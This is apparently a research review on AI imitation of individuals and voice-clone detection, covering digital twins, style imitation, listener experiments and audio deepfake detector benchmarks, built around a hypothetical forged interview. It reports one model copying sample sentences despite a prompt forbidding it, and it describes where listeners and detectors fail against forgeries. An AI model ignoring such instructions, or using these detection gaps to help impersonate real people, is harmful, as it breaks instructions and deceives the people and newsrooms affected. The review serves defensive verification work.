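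The 2024 simulations had much higher correlations, partly because the researchers calculated each one across all of one person's answers. Suppose Ann and Ben both rate holidays 7 and traffic jams 1. A twin that gives those two ratings for everybody will correlate perfectly with both of them, but it captures nothing that distinguishes them. A checker who wants to know whether an answer is Hallam's needs to know how Hallam's answers differ from other people's.

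Peng, Gui and colleagues also found that twins drifted towards stereotypes of the person's demographic group. Such a model would probably forge the answer a typical engineer of Hallam's age would give, so an answer that suits her profession would be poor evidence that she gave it.

Richer information can reduce this tendency. In the revised version of their study, Park and colleagues compared each simulation with the real person and with a generic simulation given no information about anyone. Simulations based on demographic facts agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the person only 61%. Those based on both interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The two teams' results may differ partly because of the questions they used. A standard attitude survey resembles the other surveys the model had seen, whereas the 19 new studies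 often covered subjects far from the original 500 questions.

Neither team asked the simulations to give an interview. Li and colleagues came closer by testing models against answers that public figures had given in interviews. For each person, they gave the model material from the oldest 80% of the interviews and tested it with questions from the newest 20%. The main comparison covered 100 people and 30,355 questions. Three other language models scored the content of each answer from 1 to 5, where 3 means moderate overlap with the real answer.

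When GPT-4.1 had only the person's name, its average score ranged from 2.21 to 3.27, depending on the judge. The best methods, which gave it extracts from earlier interviews, scored between 2.62 and 3.54. GPT-4.1 also contradicted known facts about the person less often. With 1,000 earlier questions and answers to draw on, its contradiction rate fell from 19.9% to 12.4% according to one judge, and from 7.1% to 5.7% according to another. The judges' rates differ by a factor of two or more, so the improvement is more certain than the exact rates.

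Fewer than 3.5% of answers about motivations and values contradicted the record, compared with between 16% and 23% of answers about social identity, such as a person's background and roles. A model can usually guess what a public figure values, but it is more likely to get facts about their life wrong. Someone checking a suspect interview will therefore probably learn more from its names, dates and places than from whether the opinions sound right.

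### Imitating a person's wording

Imitating someone requires matching their wording as well as their opinions. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), researchers gave language models a few samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of what to write next. The models partly reproduced personal style in news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts. Unrehearsed interview answers are probably closer to these informal kinds of writing.

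Newer models did little better at imitating 100 people who had reviewed products on Amazon. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three reviews by one author and asked for a review of a different type of product in the same style. They scored the results much as developers score voice clones, but with embeddings of writing style instead of voice. The embeddings of two texts by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and those of texts by different people were 0.371 apart. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if it was less than 0.265 from the author's real reviews.

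Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded. The researchers chose authors with an unusually consistent style. Most models came closer when an author was more consistent, so an average writer would probably have been harder to imitate. However, these models date from January 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

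Gemini 3 Pro had also been copying. The researchers measured the overlap between two sentences by counting the three-word sequences they share and dividing by the number of different sequences across the two. "We closed the north gate first" and "They closed the north gate first" each contain four sequences. They share three of the five different ones, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The highest overlap found for each author averaged about 0.9 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 0.33 when the researchers compared an author's reviews with one another. In one set of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews, 690 sentences matched the samples exactly, although the prompt had forbidden copying.

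The other models erred in the opposite direction, scoring between 0.09 and 0.29. Real authors repeat their favourite phrases even when the subject changes, and most of the models did so less than the people they were imitating.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared people's writing in English and Chinese with that of digital twins, some of which knew only demographic facts while others had detailed personal information. In English, the detailed information brought the content of the twins' writing closer to what people wrote but did not make the style more individual. In Chinese, the effect on content depended on the model, and for one model the extra information made the match worse. In both languages, people's writing had a higher overall density of named entities, such as people, places, organisations and dates, than the twins' writing.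 People also used a less varied vocabulary than the twins in nearly every comparison and varied the length of their sentences more.

### Deceiving people who know the target

Software can measure style, but an interview has to convince human listeners, and it matters whether they know the speaker. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, worked with ten years of one volunteer's private messages. They put 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions, to the volunteer and to several versions of a small language model answering as the volunteer. Seven of the volunteer's friends, who had known them for at least three years, and five strangers, who had read only a short profile, then ranked the replies by how likely each was to be real.

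The friends ranked the real reply first more often than any imitation, but the strangers preferred one of the imitations to the real replies, by a margin far too large to be due to chance. Most listeners are as unfamiliar with a public figure's private manner as those five strangers were with the volunteer's, so an audience's sense that an interview "sounds like him" may be very weak evidence that it is real.

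In the same experiment, further training on the volunteer's messages helped most with everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while looking up old messages helped most with opinions. Combining the two methods worked best. Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a separate version of a small model on each public figure's interviews. These versions matched the person's personality better than the same model with 100 sample answers in its prompt, but they contradicted the facts more often, in 16.6% of answers compared with 13.8%.

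*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested imitation in a live text conversation called the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be someone the interrogator knows. They discuss an invented problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules bar personal questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" because they would make the game too easy. When all the players were human, interrogators identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, about as often as they would have by guessing.

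The researchers then built an imitation of one of themselves, a 29-year-old Indonesian man. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, with his autobiography, a personality test and notes on his writing style. Before each reply, the software searched an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received and gave the model the 50 most relevant passages. His friends served as interrogators, and nobody told them that an AI was playing.

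When the system competed with one of his friends to seem like him, interrogators chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the man himself, they chose him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from guessing. Ten coin tosses can come out in 1,024 equally likely ways, and 176 of these contain seven or more heads. Another 176 contain three or fewer. The probability of a result at least as lopsided as 7 to 3 is therefore

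(176 + 176) / 1,024 = 0.34

The experiment shows that an imitation can get through ten minutes of conversation with people who have known the target for years. When asked directly afterwards, 14 of the 20 interrogators said they had not suspected an AI. The experiment does not establish that the system imitates a man better than his friends can, or that it does worse than the man himself. The system would have needed to win nine rounds out of ten to meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

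The friends' comments are more informative than the scores. The system reproduced the man's stock phrases but overused them. It opened with "Yo bruh" three times, and one friend said it used "let's gooooo" far too early, because the real man tends to save it for the end of a conversation. This is the written form of the "um" problem, since the archive contained plenty of examples of the phrase but the system did not learn when he uses it.

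The system also had trouble with memory. In one round the real man mentioned New Orleans, where he and the interrogator had been to a bachelor party. The system had the exchange in its input but did not follow up on it. Another interrogator called the system incompetent and got no reaction, though the real man "would've pushed back". Wellyanto and colleagues note that their instructions may have caused this, since they had told the model to stay on topic. A forger who wrote different instructions might get a more combative imitation.

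### Live conversation

A forger preparing a recording can revise the script for days, but a clone answering a journalist over the phone has to respond live, so the timing of its replies becomes part of the imitation.

Many voice agents chain together a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech generator. Google recommends that these agents make one speech request per turn, which can use a cloned voice. Such an agent normally waits until the other person seems to have finished, so it has trouble murmuring "mm-hm" at the right moment. Google offers a separate service, the Live API, for interactive audio.

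Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, handles two parallel streams of audio tokens, one for the user's speech and one for its own. At every step it uses both streams so far to predict the next piece of its own, which may be silence. So it can make a listening noise while the user is still talking, or stop when the user interrupts. Nvidia's PersonaPlex (2026) extends Moshi to take its voice from a sample.

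Full-Duplex-Bench, a 2025 test for such models, covers four behaviours: staying quiet when the user pauses mid-sentence, giving backchannels, taking a turn promptly and coping with interruptions. It measures how well a model converses in general, so a model that answers promptly and never interrupts would do well even if it were meant to copy someone who often interrupts. Speaker similarity scores wouldn't show this mismatch either, because they don't cover timing.

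A researcher testing turn-taking in a clone of Hallam would need her unedited recordings, since producers often shorten the silences in published ones. They could measure the gap between each question and her answer, count how often she interrupts, and compare the full range of values with the clone's. Comparing averages would not be enough. In the Personal Imitation Game's text chats, the system replied after about 25 seconds almost every time. The human players' median was 26 seconds, but their mean was 35 because they sometimes took much longer. None of the six interrogators who suspected an AI mentioned the timing.

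### The evidence for each habit

In these studies and the earlier tests of MimicLM, software reproduced some features of a person's speech much better than others. "Partly shown" means software can produce the feature, or sometimes copies it, but there is no good evidence that it does so as a particular person would. "Untested" means none of these studies measured the feature, though others may have.

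| Habit | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timbre | Shown | Human raters gave MimicLM's voices 4.62 out of 5 for closeness to the real speaker. |
| Accent | Partly shown | MimicLM and Vevo carry over some of a speaker's accent in clips of a few seconds. |
| Pace | Partly shown | Gemini 3.8 speeds up or slows down on request, and MimicLM is designed to copy the rhythm of a sample. Neither result covers how a person's pace changes with the subject. |
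| Fillers | Partly shown | Gemini 3.8 speaks any filler in its script. None of the studies tested whether software puts fillers where the person would. |
| Laughter | Partly shown | Gemini 3.8 laughs on cue. None of the studies compared a clone's laugh with its owner's. |
| Stock phrases | Partly shown | The system in the Personal Imitation Game used the right phrases too often and at the wrong moments. Most models that imitated reviewers repeated phrases less than the reviewers did. |
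| Anecdotes | Partly shown | Access to more past interviews improved factual recall, but the system with ten years of messages missed a cue about a shared trip. |
| Private knowledge | Untested | The Personal Imitation Game barred questions about it. |
| Reactions to surprise | Untested | One interrogator noticed that an insult got no reply, but the system's instructions may have been the cause. |

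## Can listeners tell? The Berkeley voice clone experiments

Most experiments on cloned voices have tested strangers with clips of a few seconds, rather than relatives listening to a full interview. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, reports one of the most detailed, with 604 listeners. Half judged whether two clips came from the same person, and usually accepted a clone as the original speaker. The other half judged whether a voice was real, and mistook about four in ten clones for real voices.

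### Sounding like someone and sounding real

The Berkeley researchers started with recordings of 220 Americans who had each read sentences aloud and answered open questions. They gave two recordings of each speaker to the 2024 version of an instant cloning service from the speech company ElevenLabs, then had the clone speak the words from that person's other recordings. The clips averaged 5.4 seconds, and the longest lasted 52.6 seconds.

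In the identity test, 304 listeners heard two clips in a row, with different words in each, and said whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices were synthetic. To make different people harder to tell apart, the researchers used speaker embeddings to pair each speaker with the most similar other voice.

| Pair of clips | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
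| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two similar speakers | 11.1% |

The medians mean that half the listeners accepted at least 83.3% of the clone pairs they heard. But only 26.6% of listeners accepted every clone pair, while 58.6% accepted every real pair from one speaker.

In the naturalness test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They had already heard two labelled examples of each kind. On average, they correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of them did no better than guessing on the clones.

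Half the clips in this test were clones, which is far more than most newsrooms would expect. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 recordings, 50 of them clones. A listener who performs like the Berkeley group would flag about 30 of the clones (60.8% of 50) and about 310 genuine recordings (32.6% of 950), so only about one in eleven flagged recordings would be a clone.

In the identity test, listeners judge whether a voice matches one particular person, and in the naturalness test, they judge whether it sounds like a person at all. A clone of Ruth Hallam, the invented engineer, could have her timbre but stress the wrong words, so that her colleagues would recognize her voice but think a machine was reading. Another clone could sound entirely human, but her colleagues would not recognize the voice as hers.

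The identity result also provides little evidence about mannerisms. In their 2024 preprint of the same title, Barrington, Cooper and Farid report instructing listeners to focus only on who was talking, "not how they are talking or what they are saying", so the 83.3% is mostly evidence about timbre.

Strangers also make mistakes about genuine recordings. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected almost 125,000 same-or-different judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, using clones made with a newer system, Cartesia's Sonic 3. Listeners answered "different" 41% of the time when comparing a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, 31% of the time when comparing two genuine recordings of one speaker, and 9% of the time when comparing two segments of a single recording.

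So a change of recording is enough to cause much of the difficulty listeners have in matching a voice. The Berkeley speakers recorded everything through one web application, probably in one sitting, which may be why listeners matched the real clips so easily. If a checker plays a disputed interview next to an old genuine one and hears two different women, that is only weak evidence of a fake.

### Real voices that sound synthetic

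Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners could barely tell clones from real voices. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 40 speakers, each from about four minutes of recordings. Each clip was a single sentence from a standard reading passage about rainbows. The researchers remade any clone with an audible fault, as a careful forger would, and removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both real and cloned clips.

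Fifty listeners called 62% of the real voices human and 58% of the clones. In a second experiment, another fifty did so for 72% and 70%. The researchers summarised these answers with d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well someone separates two categories regardless of which answer they favour:

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of clones called human)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell the two apart. The averages from the first experiment give a d′ of 0.305 − 0.202, or about 0.10, and the Berkeley averages give about 0.7.

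Both teams used ElevenLabs' 2024 technology, so the gap probably comes from the material. The London clones had longer reference samples, and the clean-up removed many sounds that listeners might have used as clues. Queen Mary University of London headlined its press statement about the study *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*. That description fits these clones in these sentences, but not the study's other synthetic voices, which ElevenLabs had invented rather than copied. Listeners judged only about 40% of those voices to be human.

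In one experiment, listeners heard the 40 real recordings mixed with the invented voices and called 81% of the real ones human. A different group heard the same recordings mixed with clones and called only 62% of the real ones human. Lavan and colleagues suggest that people second-guess themselves when the fakes are good. If people lose confidence in the same way outside the laboratory, that would help anyone who wanted to dismiss a genuine interview.

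### Length and spontaneity

An interview is longer than a test clip and much of it is unrehearsed. In the Berkeley naturalness test, listeners judged longer clips and unscripted clips more accurately. Spontaneity had a modest effect, raising the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 1.4 in the researchers' statistical model, enough to take a listener from 60% to 67% accuracy.

In the identity test, listeners also answered "same person" more often when the clips were longer. That answer is correct for two real clips but wrong for a pair that includes a clone, and the analysis combined both kinds of pair. Hearing more of a clone could therefore make a listener better at noticing that it is synthetic but also more convinced that it sounds like the person.

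The unscripted clips tended to be longer, so the first experiment could not show whether length or spontaneity helped listeners. The researchers made 25 more clips, including long scripted ones and short unscripted ones, and played them to 30 new listeners. Median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted ones and 83.3% for clips in which someone read out a question and then answered it. Accuracy also rose slightly with length (a correlation of 0.245). But length and spontaneity were still correlated in the new set, and when the researchers put both into one model, neither effect was statistically significant.

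Barrington and colleagues nevertheless suggest that people who receive a suspicious call should keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but the clips in the experiment were monologues, so it did not test responses to follow-up questions.

The way the researchers made the cloned answers may also have helped listeners, though the study did not test this. For the unscripted clips, the researchers used the speech recogniser Whisper to transcribe the speaker's words, then had the clone read the transcript. Automatic transcripts often leave out fillers and restarts. If a speaker said "I, um, I grew up near Toledo", the clone may have said "I grew up near Toledo". A listener who believed that only people say "um" would then have judged both clips correctly for a reason unrelated to the quality of the voice.

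The six clips that every listener classified correctly fit this explanation. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained background noise, mouth clicks and several disfluencies.

An experiment in Spain gives some evidence that missing words are not the only reason interviews are easier to judge than audiobooks. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) cloned voices from audiobooks and celebrity interviews and played clips of about ten seconds to 28 Spanish listeners. They also used Whisper, but two linguists corrected the transcripts so that each clone repeated the original phrase, and listeners still found the interviews easier.

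| Spanish clips | Real voices judged correctly | Clones judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 62.6% | 51.4% |
| Interviews | 77.5% | 71.1% |

The researchers think that the irregular melody and timing of spontaneous speech are hard to synthesise. For Japanese, which hardly any of the listeners understood, accuracy was 57.7% on interviews and 52.7% on audiobooks, so the benefit of spontaneous speech may depend on knowing how it should sound in that language. *Human perception of audio deepfakes* (2025), by San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues, reports a larger version of the project with 54 listeners. Their overall accuracy was 59.11%, and they also did better in their own language.

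Some listeners use hesitations to judge whether a voice is human, but speech models such as Gemini 3.8 will now speak any "um" in the script. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes an experiment with 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, in which average accuracy was below chance. The participants relied on hesitations, pauses and expressiveness, and often mistook human recordings for artificial ones. In the Berkeley naturalness test, the worst fifth of listeners mentioned breathing as often as inflection, while the best fifth relied more on the pace of speech. Many listeners also mentioned background noise, but it made no significant difference to accuracy.

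### One synthetic sentence

A forger may need to clone only one sentence, as in the version of Hallam's interview where she admits she knew about the cracked gate. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 Americans to mark the suspicious parts of 20 clips, each longer than ten seconds. Five clips were genuine, five were wholly synthetic, and ten combined genuine and synthetic speech.

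Listeners marked 29.3% of the synthetic speech in the mixed clips but only 8.3% of it in the wholly synthetic ones. The researchers suggest that nearby genuine speech gives listeners something to compare the fake with. That is mildly encouraging for anyone checking Hallam's interview, but the listeners still missed about 70% of the inserted speech, even though they knew to look for it. They also marked 11.4% of the real speech in the same clips. Hallam's one sentence would be a few seconds in forty minutes, a much smaller target than in any of these clips.

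Erscoi and Kinnunen report that the group never correctly classified a wholly synthetic clip, but they counted a clip as "wholly synthetic" only if the markings covered more than 70% of it. The group's combined markings put all five in the "partly synthetic" category, so somebody had noticed something wrong in each. However, the listeners' average confidence was 71.5%, while the group classified only 60% of the clips correctly.

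Half the time, at random, the researchers added a label saying that the clip came "from a verified source". The label had no reliable effect on accuracy.

### Listeners who know the speaker

Courts have traditionally relied on witnesses who know the speaker, so the effect of familiarity matters more for authentication than almost anything else in these experiments. The evidence on this effect is limited and mixed.

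In the Spanish experiment, listeners judged 76.7% of interview clips correctly when they knew the celebrity's voice and 73.9% when they did not, which was not a significant difference. López-Jareño and colleagues cite a survey of about 200 people by Wenger and colleagues (2021), which used older cloning software and found a large difference, with accuracy of about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones. Barnekow and colleagues cloned the voice of a university professor whom their participants knew. The participants recognised the clone as fake only 37% of the time, according to the literature review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026).

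Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other, which is closer to the case of a relative than cloning a celebrity or a lecturer. Forty-seven of these participants and 47 strangers then rated the voices. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the real recordings. People who knew the speaker rated the clones the same or lower, and their ratings depended on how closely the clone resembled the person. They evidently heard something that strangers did not. But the researchers asked for impressions, and a friend who finds a voice slightly less warm than usual may attribute the difference to the phone connection.

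Listeners can also recognise a voice without judging whether it is authentic. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), an experiment on character design, participants often recognised a familiar person's cloned voice and compared it with the original. The clone was close enough for them to identify the speaker, but it did not bring back a fuller impression of the person.

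These results do not supply the number that Wexler and colleagues said a court would need, for how much better a long acquaintance performs.

### Training and warnings

Short training has done little to help listeners detect synthetic voices. In Mai, Bray and colleagues' *Warning* (2023), 529 listeners spotted 73% of deepfakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved their results only slightly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but didn't make their judgements more accurate. The researchers see this as a reason to develop better training, since the brain apparently registers a difference that people can't yet use. However, Gohsen and colleagues' review includes one study, by Bhalli and colleagues, in which training sessions helped.

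The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that two years of progress in cloning caused the fall from Mai's 73% to Berkeley's 60.8%. According to the same review, the choice of synthesis method alone can change average accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

Nearly all these listeners knew that they might hear a fake and gave the clips their full attention. Prior warning and audio quality both affect how well people recognise synthetic speech, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Distraction may matter less than one would think. Gohsen and colleagues cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders from at least an hour of material each and played the results to 30 people. A light memory task did not generally make the participants worse at spotting clones, and they did better when they watched related news footage at the same time.

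### From five seconds to thirty minutes

Thirty minutes is about 335 times as long as the average Berkeley clip. Listeners were right 64% of the time on average across Berkeley's real and cloned clips. If every clip-length stretch of a longer recording gave independent evidence, a listener with that accuracy could judge each stretch separately and go with the majority. They would be right about 84% of the time after one minute, or eleven stretches, and almost always after thirty minutes.

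The calculation assumes the errors are independent, and they probably aren't. The same listener hears the same clone throughout, and whatever fooled them in the first minute is likely to fool them in the tenth. Lavan and colleagues found large differences between individual clones, some of which sounded more real than the person they copied. The weak correlation with length in the Berkeley follow-up also suggests that evidence builds up slowly. Listeners might be helped by faults that appear only over long stretches, such as a voice that drifts or never tires, but experiments with clips under a minute long can't test this.

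The results on strangers, including the tendency to reject real voices, apply fairly well to a journalist who has never met the speaker. The journalist should give little weight to whether an interview sounds human or synthetic. Tang and Groh tested the newest cloning system in these experiments, Sonic 3, only for identity, so the naturalness figures may overstate how well a listener could detect a clone made with Voxtral 3 or Gemini 3.8.

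A relative is in a different position because the experiments removed most of the cues a relative would use. The Berkeley team asked listeners to ignore manner and content, the London team had everyone read about rainbows, and the Spanish team left out controversial subjects. Hallam's daughter would notice if her mother got her own foreman's name wrong, or told a story about the north gate differently from how she tells it at home. She might notice this even in a transcript. These studies did not measure whether a relative could tell a good clone from the real voice by sound alone after listening for thirty minutes.

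## Can software tell? Deepfake-Eval-2024 and later detector tests

Software can measure traces in a sound wave that listeners cannot hear, and the best detectors make fewer than one mistake in a hundred on some laboratory recordings. But the same detectors may do little better than chance on recordings unlike those they were trained on. A score therefore means little unless the checker knows how well the detector performs on recordings like the one in dispute.

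### From a recording to a score

*DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026) sorts audio detectors into two families. Some learn directly from the sound wave. Others start from a large model already trained on ordinary speech, on the theory that such a model represents natural speech so fully that small departures stand out.

The second design now dominates, and a detector described in the Amphion Team's *Teffic-Audio* (2026) is a plain example. It works in four steps.

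1. A pretrained speech model turns the recording into a series of short frames and describes each one with 1,024 numbers.
2. A pooling layer combines the frames into a single list of numbers, using weighted averages and a measure of how much the frames vary.
3. A small network, the classifier, turns that list into a score between 0 and 1.
4. The user sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and the software flags any recording that scores above it.

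The developers train the detector on equal numbers of fake and genuine recordings, labelled as such, adjusting it until fakes score near 1 and genuine speech near 0. At best, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a recording is fake only if it comes from a collection like the training data, where half the recordings are fake.

The detector receives no information about who is supposed to be speaking, so it cannot flag an answer as out of character. Models of one person's behaviour are designed for that.

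### Measuring the errors

A false positive is a genuine recording that the detector flags, and a false negative is a fake that it passes. Raising the threshold for flagging a recording reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

A detector might score four fakes at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four genuine recordings at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it would miss one fake in four and flag one genuine recording in four. The two rates are equal at this threshold, so the equal error rate (EER) is 25%.

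The other common measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine recording. The eight recordings form 16 such pairs, and the fake scores higher in 13 of them:

AUC = 13 / 16 = 0.81

A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Both measures can overstate how well a detector would work in a newsroom. Researchers find the EER threshold using the correct answers, but a newsroom has to choose its threshold beforehand. If every genuine recording in a new collection scored 0.6 and every fake 0.9, the EER would be 0 and the AUC 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag every genuine recording as fake too.

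Real detectors have a milder form of this problem. In *ICLAD*, Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026) tested a widely used detector, Wav2Vec2-AASIST, with its threshold fixed at 0.5. It classified 87% of clips correctly on an older set of studio speech and 50% on fakes that had actually circulated. On the unfamiliar material, the scores of genuine and fake clips overlapped more, and the best threshold was also different.

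An AUC can also hide poor performance at the strict settings a newsroom would want. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, report an AUC of 0.822 for their company's video detector on a difficult test. When they set the threshold to flag only 1% of genuine videos, the detector caught 24% of the fakes.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Until 2025, most published results came from testing detectors on fakes that researchers had made themselves. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used media that people had suspected of being fake. Most of it came from social media posts and from TrueMedia.org, a free detection site that journalists and fact-checkers began using in April 2024. The audio part contains 56.5 hours in 42 languages, about a third of it fake.

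They tested three open detectors that anyone can download. The second column of the table gives each detector's AUC on ASVspoof 2019, a laboratory dataset that researchers have long used as a standard test.

| Detector | AUC, ASVspoof 2019 | AUC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | EER, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 55.2% | 84% |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 48.2% | 82% |
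| P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 43.0% | 86% |

The AUC fell by 48% on average. This drop is more serious than the percentage suggests, because guessing achieves an AUC of 0.5. AASIST scored slightly below 0.5. P3 caught every fake, but only because it labeled every clip fake.

For the last column, the researchers trained the detectors further on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The large improvement suggests that the original training data caused much of the failure. However, the test clips came from the same year and sources as the new training clips, so the 86% does not show how well P3 would handle fakes from a later year.

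Commercial systems did better. The researchers tested eight audio systems in the versions available in December 2024. The best reached 89% accuracy and an AUC of 0.93, but missed 16% of the fakes. No commercial system for audio, video or images reached 90% accuracy.

The 89% figure may be too high. The labelling team tried to trace each recording to its source. When that failed, they labelled audio as fake only if at least two commercial detectors rated it fake and it also either sounded synthetic or described something implausible. Commercial detectors therefore helped determine some of the labels used to test them, a limitation that Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. However, people tended to submit recordings they could not judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder to classify than the recordings a newsroom usually receives.

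Deepfake-Eval-2024 also estimates that human forensic analysts would be at least 90% accurate, based on how rarely two labellers disagreed (7.9% of the time for audio). But two labellers can agree and both be wrong, so this is weaker evidence than a test against known answers would be.

### The position in 2026

Detectors have improved since then, though unevenly. *AT-ADD* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a public challenge in which teams trained detectors on the same supplied data and then classified 146,346 speech clips. The fakes came from 27 sources absent from the training data, and the genuine clips included recordings from phones, cars and smart glasses.

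The organisers scored the entries by Macro-F1. For fakes, precision is the share of flagged clips that really are fake, and recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of this figure for fakes and the same figure for genuine clips. The organisers' strongest example detector scored 99.70% on clips from the same generators as its training data and 76.73% on the final test. The winning team, WaveShield, combined three detectors and scored 90.71%.

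The top five entries caught nearly all the fakes from most generators, but on average only 73% of those made with a program called BigVGAN. They caught between 83% and 87% of fakes that someone had played back and re-recorded.

The false positives are more worrying for anyone with a genuine interview to defend. On 3D-Speaker, a collection of real speech, the five entries wrongly flagged between 20% and 83% of the clips as fake. The same systems did much better on other collections of real speech, so a low false-positive rate on one set of recordings is weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

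Majority votes among the top three entries (89.89%) and the top five (88.94%) both scored lower than the winner alone. Agreement among detectors is less reassuring than it looks, but using more than one may still be useful because a newsroom usually can't know in advance which would perform best.

In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested open detectors on three speech generators missing from the older test sets. They generated 4,000 clips with each, using scripts from everyday dialogues. The table gives the EER.

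| Detector | Dia2 | Maya1 | MeloTTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-based | 27.20% | 35.95% | 17.05% |
| XLS-R-SLS | 7.07% | 17.60% | 27.10% |
| SSL-AASIST | 9.18% | 19.57% | 23.25% |

The detector that did worst on Dia2 did best on MeloTTS. Someone checking a recording rarely knows which program made a suspected fake, so they can't use such a table to pick the right detector. The error rates also get much worse at strict settings. To let through only 1% of the MeloTTS fakes, XLS-R-SLS would have to flag 85% of genuine clips as fake.

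Singh and colleagues work for UncovAI, which sells its own detector, and they report F1 scores above 0.98 for that detector on all three generators. They give no EER for it, so readers cannot compare it directly with the others. None of the tests in this section includes speech from Gemini 3.8 or Voxtral 3.

### How one detector scores 0.03% and 31.94%

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, compare 29 systems on five test sets, taking most of the numbers from a public leaderboard. One system, MoLEx, has an equal error rate of 0.03% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of English-speaking public figures, but 31.94% on one track of ADD 2022, a Mandarin challenge.

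Cui and colleagues suggest that detectors like this one learn shortcuts. In training, a detector may learn to rely on faint high-frequency traces that happen to separate the real clips from the fakes, but noise or compression can wipe out those traces in another collection. The explanation is plausible, but their comparison does not test it on MoLEx.

Differences in training data may explain just as much. In *MoLEx*, Pan, Sailor and Wu (2025) added small trainable modules to an unchanged pretrained speech model, and the software selects a few of these modules for each recording. When they trained the system only on ASVspoof 2019, it had an EER of 9.60% on In-the-Wild, which is 320 times the leaderboard figure. When they trained and tested it on separate parts of the same collection, the EER was 0.34% for one collection and 0.0% for another. The leaderboard version probably learned from other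 data, perhaps including recordings much like those in In-the-Wild. Cui and colleagues warn that the systems they compare had different or undisclosed training.

Their own detector's results support the same conclusion. It has an EER of 1.87% on the Mandarin set after training on about 700,000 English and Chinese clips. Without the two new techniques their paper proposes, its EER was still only 2.94%, so most of its lead over MoLEx must come from something else, and the Chinese training clips are an obvious candidate.

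Such swings are common. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, tested 15 detectors on 14 collections. Wav2Vec2-AASIST had an EER of 0.22% on ASVspoof 2019 and 46.12% on SONAR, a set of newer synthetic speech. The paper also calculated a pooled EER, which uses one threshold for all the collections together. For one detector, XLSR Mamba, the 14 separate EERs averaged 14.21%, while the pooled EER was 20.12%.

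By July 2026, *Teffic-Audio* had brought the pooled EER down to 1.454%, the best result among public systems on the leaderboard. Its developers trained it on 14 collections that included fakes and five that contained only genuine speech. Some of this training data came from the official training portions of the test collections. The result is therefore good evidence that broad training works, but weaker evidence that the system can detect fakes from new generators.

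### Unfamiliar generators and altered sound

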